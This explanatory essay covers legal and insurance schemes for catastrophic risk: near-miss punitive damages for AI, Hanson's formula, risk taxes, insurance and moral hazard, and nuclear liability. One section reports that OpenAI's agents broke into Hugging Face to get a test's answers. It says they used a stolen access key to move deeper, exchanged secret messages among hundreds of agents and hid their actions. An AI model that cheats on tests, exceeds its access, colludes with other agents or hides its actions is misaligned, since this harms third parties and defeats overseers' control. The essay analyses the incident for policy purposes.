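Weil also argues that juries don't have to be accurate. A company decides how much care to take before it knows which jury it will face, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out as long as juries have no consistent bias. Experiments with mock juries cast some doubt on that condition, because jurors tended to exaggerate how risky the defendant's conduct had been. Their punitive awards were also erratic.

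Even unbiased errors in jury awards matter when the company's assets are limited. Suppose four juries in five award no punitive damages and the fifth awards $40 billion. The average is the correct $8 billion. But after compensating the victims, the company has only $19.8 billion left to pay the $40 billion award, so it expects to pay about $4 billion in punitive damages per accident. The precaution would then save the company only about $310 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it.

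Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. Near-miss damages would strengthen that reason, because an internal test that revealed a danger could add billions of dollars to a later award. Weil's standard covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so a company gains less by staying ignorant. But it is hard for a plaintiff to prove what a test would have found if the company never ran it.

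### What American law would allow

The $8 billion award is 40 times the compensation for the small accident, and the award in the clinical-trial example is 200 times. Both are far above the single-digit ratios the Supreme Court usually allows. With a limit of nine to one, the company in the running example would pay $1.8 billion in punitive damages, and the precaution would save it $200 million a year. With a limit of one to one, the precaution would save it $120 million a year. The company would refuse the precaution in both cases.

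When there is only one kind of small accident, the ratio equals *N* / *CT*. It is therefore highest when nearly all the expected harm comes from the disaster, which is when ordinary damages deter the disaster least. Calandrillo calls the Court's limit of about ten times actual damages arbitrary, which is a reasonable criticism if the aim is deterrence.

Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and he notes that some precedents support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. But he told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make such a large change on their own. They have not followed the advice on punitive damages from Polinsky and Shavell, who he said are far more prestigious than he is. Legislation is more promising. A state could abolish the requirement by statute, which would give companies clear notice of what they might owe. That would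 answer part of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness, though the Court could still reject the ratio.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows what a claim of this kind might involve. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) says OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities without the usual safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. One agent obtained an access key and used it to move deeper into the company's network.

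Hugging Face's direct losses appear modest. Cameron's *The five-day gap* reports that the company rebuilt the compromised parts of its system, changed its credentials and hired forensic specialists. Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* adds that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they couldn't tell an investigation from a crime. Hugging Face instead used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to go through more than 17,000 actions. The data reported stolen by late July were the answers to a test of hacking skills, which Porcaro described as fairly benign.

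The larger risk was that similar agents might attack something more important. Weil's list of warning signs includes deception and a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and the agents showed both. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that several hundred of them exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages and tried to hide what they had done. Porcaro notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In OpenAI's favour, the agents' only goal seems to have been to cheat on a test. Weil accepts that a company might owe less if it could show it had good reason to be confident that its system's goals were narrow.

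The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, and that a test like this had a 1-in-5 chance of leading to such a break-in and a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to an attack that did $1 trillion of uncollectable harm. The expected harm from the larger attack would be $100 million. Dividing that by the 1-in-5 chance of a break-in would give punitive damages of $500 million, or 100 times the compensation.

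The cause of the break-in would affect that figure. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that if the cause was an engineer's mistake, OpenAI might owe little more than an apology. In Weil's terms, the dispute is partly about elasticity, which is low if correcting one setting would have stopped this break-in without making OpenAI's models any safer elsewhere. If OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents, the elasticity is high, because better containment would have reduced both risks.

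Hugging Face did not sue. Delangue said it lacked the time and resources, according to Playtech. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. That sum was not a measure of his company's losses. Near-miss damages would have made it easier for the company to sue, since lawyers might well take a $500 million claim for a share of the award.

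The first court case came from a group that the agents had not attacked. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group relied on California's laws on unfair competition and computer access, and asked the court to stop OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

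Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards. If a victim could prove this, it might amount to recklessness and justify punitive damages under existing law. An order to prevent future break-ins would not make OpenAI pay for the risk it had already taken.

### Hanson's formula

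In an earlier blog post, *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler way to charge for near misses. "Foom" is the scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it before they notice anything wrong. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be small. He reasoned that because the scenario requires so many specific conditions, there should be many accidents that meet only some of them for every full disaster. A company that had to pay more for accidents that met more of the conditions would therefore try to avoid the full disaster as well.

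He would hold AI companies strictly liable, require them to carry insurance and set damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose the numbers *M* and *F*. Unlike Weil's *N*, this *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property.

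At least three of these conditions seem to fit the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents acted independently, could do a wide range of tasks and stole the test answers. A court might also find deception and negligent monitoring. Suppose *H* and *M* are both $5 million and *F* is 2. Damages would be $80 million if three conditions were met and $320 million if five were. If lawmakers had chosen 10 for *F*, damages for five conditions would be $1 trillion.

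Hanson's formula is attractive because nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil objects that it is arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight. Juries would also still have plenty of discretion, since many of the conditions are matters of degree. He would accept a simple formula written into legislation if it roughly tracked the actual risk. Hanson's formula also doesn't adjust for how often near misses occur, so a company could reduce its bill by preventing small accidents without making the disaster less likely.

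### Charging for the risk every year

A government could also charge a company for the risk before any accident happens. In 2011, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a two-tier scheme for catastrophic risks such as deep-sea oil spills. A company would be strictly liable for harm up to the amount that it and its insurers could pay, and it would pay an annual tax equal to the expected harm above that amount.

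The company in the running example would owe tax of $800 million a year without the precaution and $400 million with it. The precaution would save the company $400 million in tax and $110 million in damages, the same $510 million as under Weil's proposal. The tax works for disasters that give no warning, and the limits on punitive damages would not apply to it. But at $400 million a year, a fund would take 200 years to reach $80 billion, ignoring interest.

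The tax encourages a company to take precautions only if the government notices them and lowers the bill. Weil told AXRP that he likes taxes on carbon because every tonne emitted at a given time does the same damage. But two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks, and he thinks those risks are easier to judge after one of the systems has failed.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, tries to solve this problem by surveying experts. Developers of the largest models would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would be the insurer of last resort, covering losses that private insurers could not. An agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, while independent experts and the developers would estimate its probability.

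Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most other people to answer honestly will earn the most by doing the same. Trout would ensure most respondents had no stake in the result, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But a developer could still exaggerate the risk from its rivals to raise their fees.

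The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors than to those with one large backer. Under the usual matching formula, a project that received $250,000 from each of four developers would end up with $4 million, including $3 million from the government, while a project that received $1 million from a single developer would get no public money.

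Trout prefers this fee to near-miss damages, partly because it gives companies a clearer signal. He thinks companies facing uncertain awards might decide that spending on good lawyers is safer than spending on safety. But his fee could share a flaw he sees in the American scheme for nuclear plants, which based fees on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question is about how likely a model trained with a given amount is to cause a disaster. A careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, unless the survey also covered each company's precautions.

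## Does insurance make a company more careful or less?

Insurance can have the same flaw as a fee that ignores a company's precautions. An insurer bears part of the company's loss in an accident, so the company has less reason to take precautions if its premium doesn't depend on them. Economists call this moral hazard.

Liability insurance pays the damages that its holder owes to other people, and for a long time many people objected to it for that reason. Shavell writes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that people in the early nineteenth century would have considered it immoral, and that the Soviet Union later banned it. It is now normal, and in 1990 American insurers made about $61 billion of the $65 billion in liability payments.

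### When the insurer can see the precautions

Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, concluded that selling liability insurance benefits society even though it changes the incentive to take care. An insurer that knows how careful its customers are will charge the careful ones less, because it expects fewer claims from them. In an example from his later article, a $1,000 safety device reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 7%. A fully insured owner who installs it pays $3,000 less for his policy, the same amount he would have saved in expected damages without insurance. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, quotes Shavell's more cautious summary that insurance provides "an appropriate substitute (but not necessarily equivalent)" set of incentives.

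That example assumes the owner could have paid the damages himself. The company with the $100 billion risk has only $20 billion, so it has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. A legislature could make insurance compulsory by requiring the company to hold a policy, or other proof that it can pay, before it starts the activity. Suppose the premium equals the expected claims, and the company's own assets go towards any damages above the policy limit. The table shows how much the $400 million precaution would save the company each year.

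| Insurance cover | Saving if the premium reflects the precaution | Saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
| $30 billion | $250 million | $100 million |
| $60 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| $80 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | nothing |

If the premium is risk-rated, meaning that it rises and falls with the customer's risk, the company buys the precaution only if its cover and its own assets together exceed $80 billion. With $30 billion of cover, the precaution would save the company $150 million in premiums and $100 million on its own expected loss. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company would still refuse.

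If the insurer can't see the precaution, the premium stays the same whatever the company does. Full cover also protects the company's own $20 billion, so it removes even the $100 million incentive the company had without insurance. The company no longer has a financial reason to spend $50 million a year on halving the risk, which would have been worthwhile without insurance. Shavell therefore thought that compulsory cover could make matters worse where insurers can't observe care, and that a ban on cover might even be the better policy.

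Compulsory insurance can still keep a company from doing too much of a risky activity. An insurer that sees no precaution would charge $1 billion a year for full cover, and the company would give up the activity because it earns only $700 million. Shavell points out that insurers can usually measure how much a company does, such as how many gallons of oil it ships, more easily than how careful it is.

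### How insurers encourage care

Petrol stations show how a risk-rated premium works. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* gives the rates one large insurer charged for underground fuel tanks. A new double-walled tank cost $185 a year to insure, and a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. Over 30 years, the discount for a double wall was worth more than $5,300 in today's money, while the better tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 extra. A past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, so owners also paid for carelessness the insurer hadn't noticed in advance.

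An insurer can also leave part of the loss with the customer, usually through a deductible, the first part of any claim, which the customer pays. Suppose the insurer in Shavell's example can't tell whether the owner has installed the $1,000 device, and sells him only $60,000 of cover. The owner has $40,000 of his own at stake, so the device saves him $1,200 on average and he installs it. The insurer knows this and can charge $4,200. Full cover would cost $10,000, because an owner with nothing at stake wouldn't install the device.

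This method fails for the company with the $100 billion risk. A deductible would have to be at least $80 billion to make the $400 million precaution worth buying, and the company has only $20 billion.

Policies also have exclusions, which are losses the insurer won't pay for. Shavell expected insurers to exclude harm from deliberate choices, such as a company's decision to ignore a safety rule, because obeying the rule costs less than insuring against the consequences. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a precaution and refuse to pay if it finds after an accident that the company didn't take the precaution. This saves the cost of checking every customer in advance, but if the company is insolvent, the refusal leaves the victims without compensation.

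Insurers still commonly do some checking before they cover a company. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue write that insurers require long applications, impose stiff penalties for false answers, and survey a company's sites before selling it environmental cover.

### Evidence from underground fuel tanks

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide this cover. Owners paid the same small fee for an old steel tank as for a new fibreglass one, and a tax on fuel supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims,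 so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. Annual leaks per 100 facilities fell from 6.51 before the change to 2.56 afterwards in Michigan (61%), and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois (46%). Some decline was likely everywhere, because federal standards were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. Yin and colleagues estimated that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks in Michigan by more than 20% relative to the other states. That came to over 3,000 avoided leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

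Moral hazard is often hard to measure because careless people may be more likely to buy insurance, so insured people can have more accidents even if insurance doesn't change their behavior. This was less of a problem in Michigan, where careful and careless owners alike had to switch to private insurance. Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums rather than prevented them, but hiding a leak was risky. Owners who failed to report one faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and regulators required an inspection whenever an owner closed or replaced a tank.

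The study shows that pricing a risk works better than charging everyone the same, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones who have to pay for their own leaks. The insurers also had far more evidence to base their prices on than any insurer has for reactor meltdowns, since Michigan had about 25,000 facilities in 1990 and probably more than a thousand leaks a year.

### Evidence from Texas oil wells

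In 2001, Texas required all oil and gas producers to provide a bond or a similar guarantee, where many had previously had no cover. A producer that abandons a well without plugging it leaves an orphan well, which can pollute groundwater. Before the change, small producers could avoid the cost by going bankrupt. With a typical bond, an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer fails to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premium on whether the producer could pay for environmental damage and how safely it had operated in the past.

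Texas producers each had to comply with the bond rule when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this timing to compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that had not yet come up for renewal.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that about 15% of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% the year before and less than 6% the year after. The exit rate that year was 28% among the smallest fifth of producers and 7% among the largest fifth, where it was unchanged from the year before. Output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental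 records.

Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, with no meaningful change among large producers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. The blowout result is less certain than the others because many records couldn't be reliably matched to a producer, so it uses statewide totals.

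The bonds had this effect even though they were small. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2026), a producer with ten wells needs a $25,000 bond, or $2,500 per well. Boomhower put the state's average cost of plugging a well and cleaning up its site at $14,300. He estimated the total damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, but warned that this figure depends on strong assumptions. A small bond could still matter because a producer that no insurer trusted would struggle to get one at an affordable price.

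But small bonds leave taxpayers to pay most of the clean-up costs. In Texas, bonds covered only a sixth of those costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Some states have started requiring larger bonds from riskier companies. Utah now does so for companies with more low-producing or "at-risk" wells, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund.

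### Can insurers do the work of regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that governments could leave some safety regulation to insurers, which keep large databases of past losses and are expert at sorting customers by risk. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they also argue that insurers, unlike regulators, have to compete with one another. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, add that small companies can escape fines by going bankrupt and that companies ignore safety mandates, but that insurance can still lead them to take the right amount of care.

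Other insurance scholars think this claims too much, and that insurers mostly limit the damage insurance does to incentives. A deductible makes an insured company more careful than it would be with full cover, but no more careful than an uninsured company that could pay for its own accidents. To reduce the risk further, an insurer must know more about safety than its customers do and have a reason to use that knowledge. Often it can charge more for a dangerous plant instead. If it pays for research into safer methods, its rivals can copy the results, and a customer that has become safer can switch insurers the next year.

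I think people disagree largely because they have different companies in mind. A strictly liable company that can pay for any accident already has the right incentive, so an insurer can at best preserve it. A judgment-proof company has too little incentive, and compulsory insurance with a risk-rated premium can supply the rest. The Texas results fit this explanation, since the rule changed how small producers behaved but hardly affected large ones.

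However, an insurer has no financial reason to worry about harm above its policy limit. Even a $10 billion policy, about the largest Weil knew of, would make the precaution worth only $150 million a year to the company. The insurer would lose as much in a $10 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it would have no reason to favour measures that made a large accident smaller.

### What makes a risk insurable

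An insurer can predict its total claims when it covers many similar risks that don't affect one another. Suppose 10,000 factories each have a 1-in-100 chance a year of a $1 million fire. The insurer expects 100 fires, costing $100 million. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so $130 million will be enough in nearly every year.

Now suppose all the factories use the same faulty part, which has a 1-in-100 chance each year of setting them all on fire. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but in any given year the insurer pays either nothing or $10 billion. Selling more policies doesn't help, because each new factory adds to the same possible loss.

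Correlated losses also affect the choice of liability rule. Franzoni (2016) found in *Correlated accidents* that when people dislike risk and harms tend to happen together, a negligence rule has an advantage because it spreads the losses from a careful company's accidents over many victims. Spreading losses this way is less attractive when each victim could lose a home or be killed.

An insurer also needs to know how likely a loss is. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 61% chance that 50 years will pass without one. If it is 1 in 200, this rises to 78%. An insurer therefore learns very little from 50 years without an accident about whether the $400 million precaution has halved the risk. The fair premium for $80 billion of cover would be $80 million a year if the annual chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, and $4 billion if it were 1 in 20. An insurer that can't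 rule out a 1-in-20 chance may refuse to sell, or charge more than the company can afford.

Even an insurer that knew the exact probability would need access to $80 billion at short notice to promise that much in cover. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $4 billion a year, on top of $800 million in expected claims. The total is almost seven times what the activity earns.

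Ordinary policies also cost more than the claims they are expected to pay, because insurers have to cover their expenses. *Efficient Liability Law with Costly Insurance* reports that this extra charge, the loading, is often 30% to 40%. If the company had the precaution in place and bought full cover, this would raise its premium from $500 million to between $650 million and $700 million. An activity that earned $1 billion a year would then close, although it would be worth $100 million a year to society before counting the loading. The loading also makes prevention more valuable, because avoiding a loss avoids the cost of insuring it. Franzoni (2026) therefore includes the loading among the factors that determine how much care courts should require.

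### Reinsurance, mutuals and catastrophe bonds

Insurers can take on larger risks by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance. An insurer that sold $80 billion of cover might keep $2 billion of the risk and pass the rest to reinsurers around the world. A reinsurer that also covers earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida can use the same capital to support all three promises, because the disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year. That makes the capital much cheaper for each policy. But the original insurer now has little reason to inspect the plant, because the precaution would reduce its own expected claims by only $10 million a year. The reinsurers would have to insist on inspections or do their own.

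Companies in the same industry can also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Suppose ten companies like the one in the example, each with $20 billion, agree to share the cost of any accident equally. An accident then costs each of them $10 billion, and together they can pay for it in full. If only one company buys the precaution, it saves just $50 million a year, and the other nine save $450 million between them. If the mutual requires all ten to buy it, each spends $400 million and saves $500 million. The members know the technology, so they can probably judge one another's precautions better than an outside insurer could.

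The ten companies would still be unlikely to form the mutual voluntarily. Membership would cost each company $900 million a year, including the precaution, while a company that stayed out and skipped the precaution would expect to lose $200 million a year in accidents. The fund could also run out if all ten used the same defective design and several accidents happened at once. Nuclear insurers pool their resources in a related way, and similar arrangements have been proposed for AI.

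Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. The investors put, say, $1 billion into a separate fund and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays the insurer and the investors lose their money. Otherwise, they get it back at the end of the term. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 each year, they lose an average of $10 million a year, so they want at least that much more than a safe investment would pay. Because the money is already in the fund, the investors can't fail to pay.

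Catastrophe bonds work best for natural disasters, because an insurer can't cause an earthquake and instruments can measure whether one was strong enough to trigger payment. But a company can affect the chance of an accident at its own plant, and bond investors can't easily check its precautions.

### Insuring research on dangerous pathogens

In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed applying these ideas to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. A laboratory would have to buy liability insurance against the harm its research might cause, and the premium would become part of the project's cost. Funders would then compare the scientific value of the work with its full cost to society. They already judge scientific value when they award grants, so no one would have to put a monetary value on the benefits.

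Suppose a project to make a flu virus more transmissible costs $2 million a year and has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the project's full cost is $12 million a year. If the researchers could learn nearly as much from a weakened strain that cut the risk by 90%, the full cost would fall to $3 million. A premium based on all the expected harm would give the researchers a strong reason to use the weaker strain and the funder a strong reason to ask about it.

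No insurer could pay $10 trillion, though. If the largest available policy covered $10 billion, the fair premium would be only $10,000 a year, and switching to the weaker strain would save the laboratory $9,000. The premium would be lower still if victims were unlikely to prove where the pandemic began. Compulsory insurance would therefore hardly affect a decision about research that could cause a pandemic. It might be worthwhile for smaller accidents, such as an infected worker starting a local outbreak, and insurers might inspect laboratories to prevent them.

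Farquhar and his co-authors also suggested an alternative that doesn't depend on insurers. A central body could commission a risk assessment, and the funder could add the resulting price to the cost of the grant. This would charge for the full $10 million, but it needs a reliable estimate of a very small probability. If one expert put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, the project's full cost would be $3 million on the first estimate and $102 million on the second.

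## How does liability work for nuclear power?

A reactor meltdown, like a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, could cost far more than any insurer would cover. The United States has dealt with this problem since 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act. The Act requires reactor owners to buy insurance, charges all of them after a large accident at any one plant, and sets a liability cap, a legal limit on the damages owed for one accident.

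### Why the industry wanted a cap

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but they couldn't buy enough insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that a major accident could have used up all the insurance then available and left the industry with enormous uninsured losses. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out unless it limited their liability. Suppliers had particular reason to worry, because a company that earned a few million dollars from selling a part could be sued over the whole disaster.

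Insurers were cautious too, because they had no record of accidents to estimate the risk from, few reactors to spread it over, and little premium income to pay for a catastrophe. They formed a pool in which many companies each took a small part of the risk, and together offered $60 million of cover. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total, $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices.

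The Act also channels liability to the reactor's owner, whose insurance covers its suppliers too. Since 1966, owners have had to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which makes liability for the worst accidents strict. Victims of such a release have to prove the injury or damage, its cost and its link to the radiation, but not that anyone was careless.

### The layers of payment

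According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, and the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, and ignoring expenses, insurers would break even if a site used up its whole policy about once every 450 years. In *Insurance*, American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this cover, describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so less money might be available for a second accident there.

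If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays a retrospective premium, a charge due only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can raise about $15 billion. If that isn't enough, owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. With the surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, the most the industry has to pay for one accident.

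If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to consider further compensation. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. This promise therefore gives victims less protection than a government guarantee to pay every claim.

Congress created the second layer in 1975 to replace public money. Owners at first owed up to $5 million per reactor. In 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which raised the total that owners could contribute to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, this reached the original cap of $560 million, and the government's commitment to pay for accidents at large reactors ended. Congress later raised the charge per reactor, which now rises with inflation.

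### A $50 billion accident

Suppose an owner has only one reactor, and an accident there does $50 billion of harm to the public. This is severe but within the range plant owners have considered. Arceneaux and colleagues collected owners' estimates of the off-site cost of their most extreme accidents, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The table assumes that every owner pays its full share.

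| Who pays | Amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $500 million | 1.0% |
| The damaged reactor's owner | $166 million | 0.3% |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | 31.2% |
| Taxpayers if Congress agrees, otherwise victims | $33.7 billion | 67.5% |

The money would also arrive slowly. Owners can be charged at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the second layer would raise no more than $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay out in full. Once payments passed 15% of the available funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for which claims to pay first. Victims could not claim on their own insurance in the meantime, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

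Congress limited the retrospective premiums owed each year because they provide money only if the companies that owe them can pay. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected owners and found that they could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. Above that, smaller owners and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, examined the same rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to cover their debts.

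The size of the fund depends on the number of operating reactors, not on how much harm an accident could cause. The United States had 110 reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and each one that leaves the scheme now reduces the cap by $166 million. Small reactors add little to the fund. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor and would owe $166 million instead of $996 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer, and the cap for an accident at one of them is still $560 million, most of it public money.

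### Why reactor owners watch one another

The shared layer gives each owner a financial interest in how safely the others operate. Suppose the reactor in the example has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of the $50 billion accident, and its owner could halve that chance. This would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year. It would save the owner only about $8,300 a year in expected retrospective premiums, but would save the owners of the other 94 reactors a total of about $780,000.

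The charge doesn't reward care, because well-run and badly run reactors owe the same amount. Owners therefore need another way to put pressure on a careless owner. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

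INPO's influence comes partly from insurance. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up the plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, sells this cover, and its members must join INPO. ANI also sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners.

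Retrospective premiums are probably not the main reason this works. The saving in the example is $780,000 a year, or about $8,300 for each of the 94 reactors, which would hardly pay for an inspection. Owners have much more to fear from losing public trust, because a serious accident at one plant could lead to stricter rules or closures at all of them. Trout lists this shared reputation, along with peer pressure and the constant threat of regulation, among the conditions that made self-regulation effective.

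### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. Insurance adjusters were ready by then, and they advanced people money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Some did, sending back several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

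The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers had paid about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million to handle and fight claims. The first layer of coverage paid for all of it, and no accident since has required the second.

The owner's losses were far larger. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, almost 14 times the payments for harm to the public. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that insurers paid the owner $300 million under its property policy. Because a meltdown could destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, an owner has a strong reason to prevent one even if it expects to pay the public very little. But the loss of the reactor is much the same whether or not radiation escapes the building, so it gives the owner less reason to spend money on limiting harm to people outside.

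### How large is the subsidy?

The cap on liability spares owners the cost of insuring against damage above that amount, and economists treat this saving as a subsidy. Industry representatives have denied that it is a subsidy, because owners pay for the cover the Act requires and no accident has exceeded the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that owners benefit even without such an accident, just as he would benefit if the government paid for his car insurance, whether or not he crashed.

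If *L* is the harm a reactor does in a year and *C* is the cap, the yearly subsidy *S* is the expected harm above the cap:

*S* = ∫ *P*(*L* > *x*) d*x*, for all values of *x* above *C*.

Each dollar of possible harm above the cap is weighted by the chance that an accident is bad enough to reach it. Accidents that large have been too rare for anyone to know that chance.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) tried to infer the subsidy from insurance prices. Dubin and Rothwell took the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss, and fitted a log-logistic curve, which allows for a small chance of enormous losses. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million. Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988, which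 should have reduced the subsidy. Heyes gives the top of their range as $33 million in 2001 dollars, apparently for the higher cap.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting this would reduce the annual subsidy per reactor from $33 million to between $3.3 million and $8.3 million. For the 103 reactors in the scheme in 2002, the annual total would fall from about $3.4 billion to between $340 million and $850 million.

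Heyes didn't think his own correction was any closer to the truth. Both estimates assume that someone at an insurance company knows the real risk and has priced it correctly. He wrote in *Regulation* that no such person exists, and that insurers and economists were in "symmetric ignorance" of the risk.

A small change in how quickly accidents are assumed to become rarer as they get larger can greatly change the expected harm above today's $16.3 billion cap. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of doing more than $500 million of harm, and the worst possible accident does $500 billion. If an accident ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, the expected harm above the cap is about $170,000 a year. If it is about a third as likely, the expected harm is $2.6 million a year, or 15 times as much. Premiums for the first $500 million of cover can't show which assumption is right.

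Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even a subsidy of $33 million a year comes to only about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

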